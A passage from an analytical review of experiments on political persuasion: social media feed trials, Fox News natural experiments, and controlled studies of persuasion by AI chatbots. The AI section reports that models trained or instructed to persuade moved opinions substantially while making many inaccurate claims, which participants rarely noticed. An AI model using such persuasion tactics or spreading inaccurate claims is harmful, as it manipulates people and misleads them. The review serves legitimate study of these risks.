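If a trial rules out effects above 0.04 SD, the largest original influence compatible with it is 0.04 ÷ (1 − *k*), where *k* is the share of that influence that survives removal. The limit stays at 0.04 SD if nothing survives, but rises to 0.4 SD, a large effect, if 90% does. The X results suggest that *k* is close to 1 over seven weeks. If so, we can learn almost nothing about the original influence from a removal trial. If 14% survives, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found months after conversations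 with AI, the limit is 0.047 SD, only slightly above 0.04 SD.

This asymmetry weakens some of the 2020 null results more than others as evidence about how platforms shaped opinion before 2020. It matters most for older attitudes, such as party loyalty and opinions of a president who had been in office for almost four years. Nobody had seen the political ads of October 2020 in earlier years, or heard claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Removing new material like this amounts to never having shown it, so the published limits need little adjustment.

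Gauthier and colleagues think their explanation also accounts for a difference between the two main kinds of 2020 trial. People switched to a chronological feed still see posts from accounts the algorithm led them to follow, but people who leave the platform do not. Leaving should therefore have larger effects, and the researchers cite the drop in the Trump vote among people who left Facebook. The prediction is reasonable, but the estimate of that drop is too uncertain to support it much.

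A chronological feed might also have effects that appear only when everyone uses it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analyzes debate across a whole platform and finds that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no change in individual users' affective polarization. However, this result concerns the structure of the debate, and people can hear a wider range of voices without changing their opinions.

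### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's two feeds differ in many ways. To test the effect of one kind of content alone, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds as they loaded. They described the work in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

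When a participant opened X, the extension sent the incoming posts to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The server returned the reordered feed within about three seconds. In one experiment, the server moved flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, it added flagged posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party. Control groups used the same extension, but their feeds were unchanged.

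The trials took place in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven of treatment. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that increased them. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6%, or about 17, met the definition of hostile. The first treatment cut the number of hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 a day, and the second raised it by 23%, or about four a day.

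People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more felt 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each result only just passes the usual threshold, with *P* values of 0.035 and 0.036, but they came from separate groups and both went in the predicted direction. If the treatment did nothing, the chance of two such results would be about

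0.0175 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0003

or one in 3,000. Real effects are therefore likely, though their size is uncertain.

Adding four posts a day had about the same effect as removing 15. This would fit the X feed experiment, where adding also had more effect than removing. But the intervals are wide, and the researchers chose the added posts from the most hostile ones available, so each may have been stronger than a typical removed post.

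Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because the final survey came the day after the treatment ended. Short surveys placed in the feed showed that the treatments also shifted anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions. The change in warmth towards the other party might fade as well. Piccardi and colleagues rightly answer that a platform could apply the new ranking permanently, but users might get used to it.

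The treatment reached only the desktop version of X. The researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, which removed about a quarter of the people they screened. About a quarter of those who enrolled did not finish, with no sign that the treatment affected who dropped out. Most participants (74%) did not notice any change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

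Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that a two-point shift may look small but is meaningful, since it equals about three years of natural change. The comparison is accurate, but it mostly shows how slowly these feelings change in the population. It also doesn't apply to policy opinions, which the trial was not designed to change.

### Five new algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale, changing the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five algorithms, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers.

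Two of the algorithms moved constructive posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth replaced them with posts that challenged political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative's praise for a Democrat. The fifth added stories from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

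Averaged over all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, with an interval of about 0.003 to 0.051. One part of the index, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, shrank by about 1.5 points, but this was not significant by itself at the 5% level. Roughly half of that narrowing seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own side. The largest reductions in polarization came from adding news (0.044 SD) and from the algorithm that also demoted outrage (0.042 SD). The other three had smaller effects that were not significant.

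The study ran for six months, but participants had spent only about three to four months with their new feeds by the last survey in mid-January 2025, because two algorithms started in early September 2024 and the other three in October. Exposure was also low, with the extension recording only about nine minutes of active use per day across the three platforms and participants' phones showing the normal feeds. Stray and colleagues think this led them to underestimate what a platform could achieve, and that the effect would grow further if politicians and journalists adapted to the new ranking. The first claim is plausible, but the second is a guess that no experiment on scattered individuals can test.

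One reason for caution is that the reported significance levels do not correct for the number of tests. The researchers had planned ten primary outcomes and found significant changes in three of them, which were polarization, time spent on the platforms, and users' experiences, which got slightly worse. The polarization result has a *P* value of about 0.024, and the simplest correction multiplies this by ten, to 0.24. The milder method that the 2020 teams used would probably also have left it above 0.05. In favor of the result, all five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, although they were all compared with the same control group.

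The other limitation is attrition. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and 16,823 installed the extension and completed the first full survey. The researchers kept those who left the extension installed for at least a week, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey. Dropout did not differ between the treatment and control groups, so it probably did not cause the effect, but the people who stayed may react differently from those who left.

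Stray and colleagues also checked whether X alone was responsible for the effect. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, the reduction was 0.015 SD and not significant, which would imply a reduction of about 0.04 SD among those who had. But when they excluded only people who spent more than five minutes a week on X, the estimate was again 0.027 SD, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on X.

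### How far the results conflict

The table shows the main results on one scale. The figures for Piccardi and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 25, and the second and third intervals for the X feed experiment are calculated from *P* values.

| Change | Outcome | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | Affective polarization | −0.031 (−0.062 to just under 0) |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | Trump favorability | −0.013 (−0.030 to 0.005) |
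| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook, 2020 | Affective polarization | within 0.03 of zero; beyond ±0.12 ruled out |
| X algorithm on, 2023 | Conservative views on issues | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) |
| X algorithm on, 2023 | Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (−0.04 to 0.03) |
| X algorithm off, 2023 | Conservative views on issues | 0.017 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| Fewer hostile posts on X, 2024 | Warmth towards the other party | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
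| More hostile posts on X, 2024 | Warmth towards the other party | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) |
| New algorithms on three platforms, 2024–25 | Affective polarization | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) |

The results on affective polarization hardly conflict. Leaving Facebook in 2020 and using the new algorithms tested in 2024 reduced it by almost the same amount, and both confidence intervals barely exclude zero. Allcott and colleagues counted their estimate as a null result because it failed the correction for multiple tests, while Stray and colleagues counted theirs as a success. Sorting the studies by whether they found effects would therefore separate two very similar estimates.

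Piccardi and colleagues found larger effects than the 2020 trials did, but they also greatly reduced exposure to hostile posts, which the 2020 trials had barely changed. They removed about 15 hostile posts a day, while the trial on like-minded sources removed only about one uncivil post a day. The definitions differ, but not enough to explain such a large difference. Their outcome also covers only feelings about the other party, so the full gap between feelings about the two parties may have changed by less in standard deviations.

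The results on issue opinions are harder to reconcile. Leaving Facebook changed opinions of Trump by at most 0.03 SD, while X's algorithm changed issue opinions by around 0.12 SD. The effects probably differ partly because the experiments measured different opinions. Most Americans had firm opinions of Trump by 2020, but fewer had firm opinions of Zelensky in 2023. The X experiment supports this explanation, since the same participants changed their views on issues but kept their party loyalties.

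The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Gauthier and colleagues classified nearly half of the posts in their participants' feeds as political, compared with 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Piccardi and colleagues found a lower average share on X, 17% before they screened anyone out, but this is still more than twice the Facebook figure. An owner's preferences may also matter, and X can change its algorithm at any time, so even the 2023 result may not describe X today.

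The remaining possible explanation is the direction of the change, but its effect is hard to separate from the platform's. Researchers would have to switch Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it, and few such people remain. Until the two effects can be separated, the difference between 0.03 SD on Facebook and 0.12 SD on X is best treated as a rough measure of how far off a result can be when a forecaster applies it to another platform.

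## Natural experiments on whole populations over years

The experiments described so far changed what scattered individuals saw, usually for a few weeks or months. Effects may build up too slowly for such short trials to detect. If a medium moved opinion by 0.01 SD a month, the change would be negligible after five weeks but would reach 1.2 SD after ten years if none of it faded. Trials on individuals also miss equilibrium effects, as a small example shows.

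Suppose everyone in a town uses a platform, and researchers pay a few residents to leave it. A story about a polluting factory then spreads on the platform, and hearing it moves people 5 points against the factory's owner. Those who left may still hear the story from friends at lunch, from a mayoral candidate's speech, or from the local paper, which prints it because so many readers are sharing it. If they have an 80% chance of hearing it in one of these ways, they move by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points on average, while those who stayed move by 5, so the trial finds an effect of 1 point. But if nobody would have heard the story without the platform, the platform's effect on the town is 5 points.

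The trial can also overstate the change in the town. If the owner responds with a campaign that moves everybody back by 5 points, the town ends up where it began, but the trial still finds an effect of 1 point.

Natural experiments get around part of this problem by comparing whole places that received a medium at different times. If the Republican vote rises by 4 percentage points in towns with a new channel and by 3.5 in similar towns without it, the estimated effect is 0.5 points. This estimate includes the effects of local conversation, newspapers and campaigns, and it can cover several years. It leaves out national responses, such as a president's speech, because they reach both groups of towns. Because the channel wasn't assigned at random, the estimate also depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

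### Fox News on cable

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative 24-hour news channel, in October 1996. Cable companies had few free slots and negotiated separately, so neighboring towns often got the channel in different years. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences in timing to study 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox on cable by November 2000. They measured how much the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000, and their estimate of Fox's effect depends heavily on which towns they compare.

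| Comparison | Effect of Fox on the Republican share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All towns, no adjustment | −0.25 (−0.98 to 0.48) |
| Adjusted for population traits | 0.27 (−0.20 to 0.74) |
| Also adjusted for the size of the cable system | 0.80 (0.29 to 1.31) |
| Same, within congressional districts | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.72) |
| Same, within counties | 0.69 (0.41 to 0.97) |

Fox mostly went to big cable systems with many channels, which served places that differed politically from the rest. DellaVigna and Kaplan prefer the last two rows because, among nearby towns with similar cable systems, earlier votes did not predict which towns got Fox. They assume the timing within these groups was essentially luck.

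As a check, they looked for an effect of Fox where there could be none. Towns that got the channel between 2000 and 2003 had not moved towards the Republicans by 2000, which is reassuring. Towns that had Fox by 2000 had not moved significantly towards the Republicans before the channel existed either. But the tests for these towns used fewer towns and had margins of 0.5 to 0.6 points, so they could have missed a trend as large as the estimated effect.

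Fox was available to about 34% of people, so the midpoint of the two preferred estimates, 0.55 points, implies a national shift of roughly 0.34 × 0.55 = 0.19 points, or 200,000 votes. The same calculation gives about 10,800 votes in Florida, where George W. Bush's 537-vote win decided the presidency. The Republican share also rose by 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox hardly covered, so the channel seems to have moved people's politics in general and not just their view of Bush. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels.

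The exact figure is less certain than the intervals in the table suggest. An earlier draft by the same researchers found no effect, because it counted small towns as heavily as large ones and included towns with unreliable data. They had good reasons for changing this, but the result depends on those choices and so deserves some caution. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group had Fox on cable. With better data, the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Random errors of this kind normally make an effect look smaller, so correcting them should have raised the estimate. The errors may not have been random, or the original figure may have been partly luck.

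Even a small change in votes can mean a large effect on each viewer if few people are watching. Viewing diaries suggest that having Fox on cable raised the share of residents who watched for at least half an hour a week by 3.71 percentage points in the comparison within districts and 2.51 in the one within counties. Dividing votes by viewers gives

0.42 ÷ 3.71 ≈ 11% and 0.69 ÷ 2.51 ≈ 27%

DellaVigna and Kaplan's full formula, which adjusts for turnout and for viewers who already voted Republican, implies that Fox won over 11 to 28% of its non-Republican viewers. This estimate falls to 3 to 8% if the audience includes everyone who remembers watching in the past week, so the choice of audience measure changes the result more than threefold. Kim and Carlson (2026) note that exposure to news was hard to measure even when there were only three television channels. The 11 to 28% range is probably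 too high, because far more people will have watched Fox at some point in four years than in any one diary week.

### Channel numbers

By 2002 the vast majority of cable subscribers could get Fox, which left few towns without it to compare, so Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's position in the local lineup instead. People looking for something to watch tend to start among the popular channels, which usually have low numbers, so Fox gets more viewers as channel 25 than as channel 65. A channel number one standard deviation lower meant that the average household watched about 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week and that the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote was about 0.3 percentage points higher. The same increase in viewing of MSNBC, a rival that had only recently turned liberal, had no clear effect on the vote, though the estimate was imprecise.

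This method assumes that cable companies did not give Fox better channel positions in places that already liked it. Martin and Yurukoglu found no link between Fox's channel position and local votes or donations in 1996. They also looked at satellite subscribers, who see the same national lineup wherever they live. Satellite subscribers in areas where Fox had a low cable number did not watch more Fox, as they would have if the low number were merely a sign of a conservative area.

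The researchers then built a model in which people choose news that suits them and their views move towards its slant. In this model, removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. Ali Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that these effects were larger than the researchers had expected. They attribute the growth in the effect to Fox's bigger audience and more conservative slant, so it is not evidence that the effect on each viewer accumulated.

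 It would be wrong to treat 6.34 points as a measurement. The data show the effect of 2.5 extra minutes a week, while the average viewing time was about 60 minutes, and simple scaling gives

0.3 × (60 ÷ 2.5) = 7.2 points

The model's figure for 2008 is close to this, so it relies on scaling up a small change by a factor of about 24. People who watch Fox because of its channel number are also likely to be casual viewers, who may be easier to sway than loyal ones.

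Later research supports a growing effect but casts doubt on the early figures. *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect grew between 2004 and 2016 and was about 0.6 points in 2020 for a one-SD difference in channel position. Their final paper, *From viewers to voters* (2024), found only minimal effects in 2000 and 2004, according to the blog post *The impact of Fox News on American democracy* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with a modeled effect of 3.59 points in 2004. The final paper also reports that Fox moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right, whereas short trials have mostly found party loyalties the hardest thing to change.

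### How politicians and activists responded

Research on Fox also gives some of the best evidence of equilibrium effects. Pacific Standard's *The Fox News Effect* describes findings that members of Congress with Fox in their districts behaved as if they expected more Republicans to vote. *A New Sheriff in Town*, the introduction to a book on the subject, concludes that Fox changed American politics partly through elected politicians, though less uniformly and strongly than many people assume. Ash and colleagues found that places with more exposure to Fox had lower local government revenue and spending, partly because local politicians changed what they campaigned on. Those budgets would also have affected residents who never watched Fox.

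The most recent example concerns the Tea Party, a movement that pulled the Republican Party to the right from 2009. In *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, Li and Martin (2025) again used channel positions and found that exposure to Fox did not noticeably increase attendance at the first big rallies in April 2009. Later in the 2010 election cycle, exposure raised donations to Tea Party candidates, but not to other Republicans, and increased the Tea Party's share of the vote in Republican primaries. The voting data cover only 74 of the movement's 173 House candidates, in 16 states.

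These effects came mainly from committed Republican donors and voters. Someone who switches from a mainstream Republican to a Tea Party candidate in a primary still votes Republican in November, so a survey of party loyalty or voting intentions would record no change. But everyone would have a different set of candidates to choose from in the general election.

### Mobile internet and trust in governments

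*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for everyday use of social media and video. It combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, and compared changes in opinion between regions that got 3G earlier and later. On average, approval of the government fell as coverage grew.

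The comparison assumes that without 3G, approval would have followed the same path in these regions. That could be wrong, because phone companies tend to build first where incomes are rising, and rising incomes may change opinions too. So the researchers also used data on lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks for reasons unrelated to politics.

Guriev and colleagues found that approval of government fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and fell further where they censored traditional media. The effect reversed in the few countries with the least corruption. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their government as corrupt. These findings strengthen the study's case because economic growth alone would not easily explain them all.

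In Europe, the spread of 3G reduced the vote for governing parties and raised it for populist opposition parties, but not for other opposition parties. The shift had a consistent direction, but it was against whoever was in power, so it could move one country left and its neighbor right. The main remaining doubt is whether social media caused the shift, because a 3G connection also brings messaging, news sites and video. In slides from 2019, Guriev and colleagues acknowledged that they could not identify the exact mechanism in a study of so many countries.

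### Twitter's early spread

For Twitter alone, the variation comes from South by Southwest, an annual festival in Austin, Texas. Twitter advertised there in March 2007, and its growth rate quadrupled. People join a social network because others they know are on it, so people in the home counties of those who had attended adopted Twitter earlier. This shaped where Americans used Twitter for years afterwards, the researchers explain in an article for VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research.

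In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz found that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2016 and 2020, but had little effect on congressional elections or earlier presidential ones. They think Twitter's relatively liberal content persuaded moderates to vote against Donald Trump. They assume that counties with a head start in Twitter adoption would otherwise have voted like similar counties, and the election results of the two groups did not differ before Twitter existed.

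People who went to a technology festival in 2007 may have come from counties that would have disliked Trump anyway. If those counties had been becoming more Democratic in general, their votes for Congress should have shifted too, and they hardly did. But a dislike of Trump in particular would produce the same pattern the researchers found, and elections before 2016 cannot rule it out.

The effect is also in the opposite direction from the one Gauthier and colleagues found when they switched on X's algorithm in 2023. Both results could be right, because the platform's owner, algorithm and much of its political content had changed in between. A forecaster who projected the 2016 and 2020 effect forward would have got the direction wrong.

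### A month of CNN for Fox viewers

*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) describes a trial that falls between the two designs, because it randomly assigned individuals but had them watch a lot of one-sided television. The researchers paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, a rival news channel to the left of Fox, for a month in September 2020. Fortune (2022) reports that the 763 participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) adds that 92% considered themselves Republicans. The treatment group, a little over 300 people, earned $15 an hour and took quizzes to show they had been watching. They watched nearly six hours of CNN a week, about 25 hours in all.

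The participants learned about events that Fox had covered less, and they became more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of Trump. Their party identity and their views on race, climate and policing did not change. Broockman and Kalla call the likely mechanism "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel leaves out news that would hurt its side. Even people loyal to a party could change their minds when they learned about a problem they had never heard of.

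The unchanged views are weaker evidence than they look. With groups of about 300 and 460 people, the margin of error is around 0.15 SD before any adjustment for earlier answers, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on X. The trial also did not require people to give up Fox, and some recorded it to watch later, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. The researchers said their design was poorly suited to measuring wider effects, such as changes in what other media cover or how politicians behave.

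### Where the long and short studies conflict

The Fox estimates for 2000 are consistent with the trials in which people left Facebook. A gain of 0.55 percentage points in vote share is about 0.011 on the −1 to 1 scale used for the Trump vote, and the Facebook trial had a margin of error of about 0.02 on that scale. An effect that may have decided a presidential election would therefore have been too small for one of the largest social media experiments to detect. An effect of 6.34 points would be 0.127, about six times the margin of error, so effects that large would have to build up over years, depend on equilibrium responses or come from a much more persuasive medium than Facebook.

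The results conflict more clearly on party identity. Seven weeks of X's algorithm and a month of CNN did not change it, while two decades of Fox apparently did. Slow accumulation is a natural explanation, but friends who change sides and local politicians who campaign differently could have the same effect, and comparisons between places cannot separate these causes. They also cannot show whether the effect would last without Fox, because towns that got Fox kept it.

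The short trials are better protected against wishful analysis because the 2020 teams preregistered their analyses, while DellaVigna and Kaplan's result rose from no effect to 0.4 or 0.7 points as they revised their methods. Preregistered trials therefore deserve more trust than any single natural experiment on the size of an effect. But these trials cannot test whether effects grow over years. The best evidence available on that question is the Fox research, which covers several elections and uses two sources of variation.

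The clearest effects come from media that consistently favor one side. Fox News moved votes to the right, a month of CNN moved some of its viewers' opinions to the left, and the progressive creators in the trial by Chmel and colleagues also moved their followers to the left. Removing political ads from both parties changed almost nothing on average. A forecast of average opinion therefore depends more on whether a medium's political content consistently favors one side than on how much of it there is.

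## Controlled experiments on persuasion by conversational AI

An AI model instructed to argue for one position is about as one-sided as a medium can be. Researchers have tested such models on more than 100,000 people, and the immediate effects are mostly far larger than any in the social media experiments. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the AI and how much from how the experiments work.

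### The standard design

Most of these trials follow the design of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in which people rate a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the AI. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics, or has no persuasive conversation. Researchers need this group because people's ratings can change without any persuasion. If the average goes from 50 to 62 after a persuasive conversation and from 50 to 52 after a neutral one, the effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 points.

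Asking beforehand also makes these trials more precise than their size suggests. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Differences in what people thought beforehand explained nearly all of the variation in their later answers, about 94%. Only the remaining variation adds to the margin of error:

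remaining SD = SD × √(1 − 0.94) ≈ 0.25 × SD

The margin was therefore about ±0.9 points, instead of the ±3.5 that the simple formula for two groups would give.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest study, which consisted of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, and varied the models' size, training and instructions. Opinions shifted by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

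Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1). Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. Having models imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. They then trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and the chatbot sent whichever of at least 12 candidate replies scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, which had averaged 7.3. For one small model, the effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as a much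 larger version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

Instructions made a difference too. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to use moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, or deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument with personal information, a common fear since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added only about 0.4 points.

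The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, according to an automated check whose results agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when its instructions called for information and 78% otherwise. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains in persuasion, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because the models had to produce many claims quickly.

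Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed, with 30% of the model's claims inaccurate. A forecaster should treat these figures as a ceiling for a single conversation with the models of early 2025, since few everyday chatbots are instructed to persuade by any means.

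### Familiar candidates and unfamiliar questions

How much people change their minds depends a good deal on the subject. Lin and colleagues ran similar trials on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalized some psychedelic drugs. The table compares people who talked with chatbots arguing for opposite sides. The effects in SD are rough conversions from the published regressions.

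| Choice | Difference between the two chatbots, in points | In SD |
|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 0.07 |
| Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 0.27 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 0.26 |
| Psychedelics measure, people without extreme views | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) | 0.8 |

These figures are not directly comparable to those of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, because each is the difference between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions. If the two American chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points, or 0.03 SD. That is about the largest effect on Trump favorability compatible with the results of the 2020 Facebook deactivation trial. One conversation with an AI may therefore affect answers to this kind of question about as much as five weeks without Facebook.

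As in the X experiment, opinions that people had held for years seem to have moved least, whereas few people in Massachusetts had probably thought much about psychedelics. But the trials also differed in their participants and chatbots, which may explain part of the difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found the same tendency within one set of experiments, where AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The psychedelics result carried over to views on legalizing drugs in general, but not to views on cannabis, on which most people presumably already had an opinion.

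Facts seemed to matter here too. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the effect fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, more than half in both countries. Dropping personalization in Poland made no clear difference.

### Chatbots against campaign videos and plain text

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the kind of video that campaigns already use, in a survey of 12,988 people in August 2025. Some participants talked with one of four models, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds making the same case, or a video unrelated to politics. The outcome was the share of people who supported the policy, so the effects are in percentage points. The chatbots raised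 support by 20.3 percentage points and the campaign video by 13.5.

The evidence on a second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used a result from their own earlier study. In that study, the video moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points, or 5.9 after reweighting to match the new participants. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points. Reweighting therefore increased the chatbots' lead from 3.9 points to 7.7, even though the two samples looked similar.

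On immigration, the video had two thirds of the chatbots' effect and took a minute or less, while the typical conversation took seven turns. The video's effect is also surprisingly large. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of real political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and removing all political ads from people's feeds in 2020 had no significant effect on attitudes. People change their vote less easily than their view of tuition rules, which explains some of the gap. But much of it probably arises because researchers asked people for their opinion right after they had paid close attention to one side, as they also did with the chatbots.

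In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on another 6,157 people, this time without a video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of participants, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. Telling the models to use information, which had consistently increased persuasion in the British study, raised the effect of Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points.

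Conversation itself may add less than one would expect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by the same AI models instead of talking with them. The messages moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and a conversation added another 2.9 and 3.6, so text alone produced about two thirds of a conversation's total effect. The researchers note that smaller recent studies had found no advantage for conversation. In their earlier study, Chen, Kalla and Le also found no significant difference between an older Claude model and persuasion by humans. The British experiments were far larger, so the best current estimate is that conversation helps. But a conversation usually contains much more than 200 words of text, which may explain some of its advantage.

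### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

To find out whether skilled people could do better, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat, in points |
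|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI models | about 13 |

The researchers gave the humans a fair chance. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. For the coaching, debaters spent another eight hours with a practice tool. It let them debate the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.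 No individual was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

The most obvious difference was volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its effect dropped by 4.2 points and matched that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

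Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than humans because it makes more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness.

This is impressive, but their own numbers suggest that it is not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they must have gone from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as they did, and persuaded no better. Going from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points, which is about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the debaters should have trailed the slowed-down AI by

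2.6 × log₂(12 ÷ 4.6) ≈ 3.6 points

and the interval rules out a gap that large. Claim for claim, the debaters seem to have been more persuasive. The delay may also have hurt the AI for other reasons, since participants enjoyed those conversations less.

Chen, Kalla and Le found similar results when they had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten techniques. Citing explicit sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest a petition because someone already seems convinced. Still, a forecaster should not assume that future models will become more persuasive simply by producing more facts, especially since people can absorb only a limited number.

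Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### How much of the effect lasts

All of these effects are immediate, but a forecaster needs to know how much remains after weeks or months. Three of the studies included follow-up surveys.

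| Trial | Time until follow-up | Immediate effect | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 1 month | about 9 points | 36 to 42% of the effect |
| Harris against Trump, Lin and colleagues | over 1 month | 2.9 points between chatbots | about 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
| AI models, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
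| Human persuaders, same study | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

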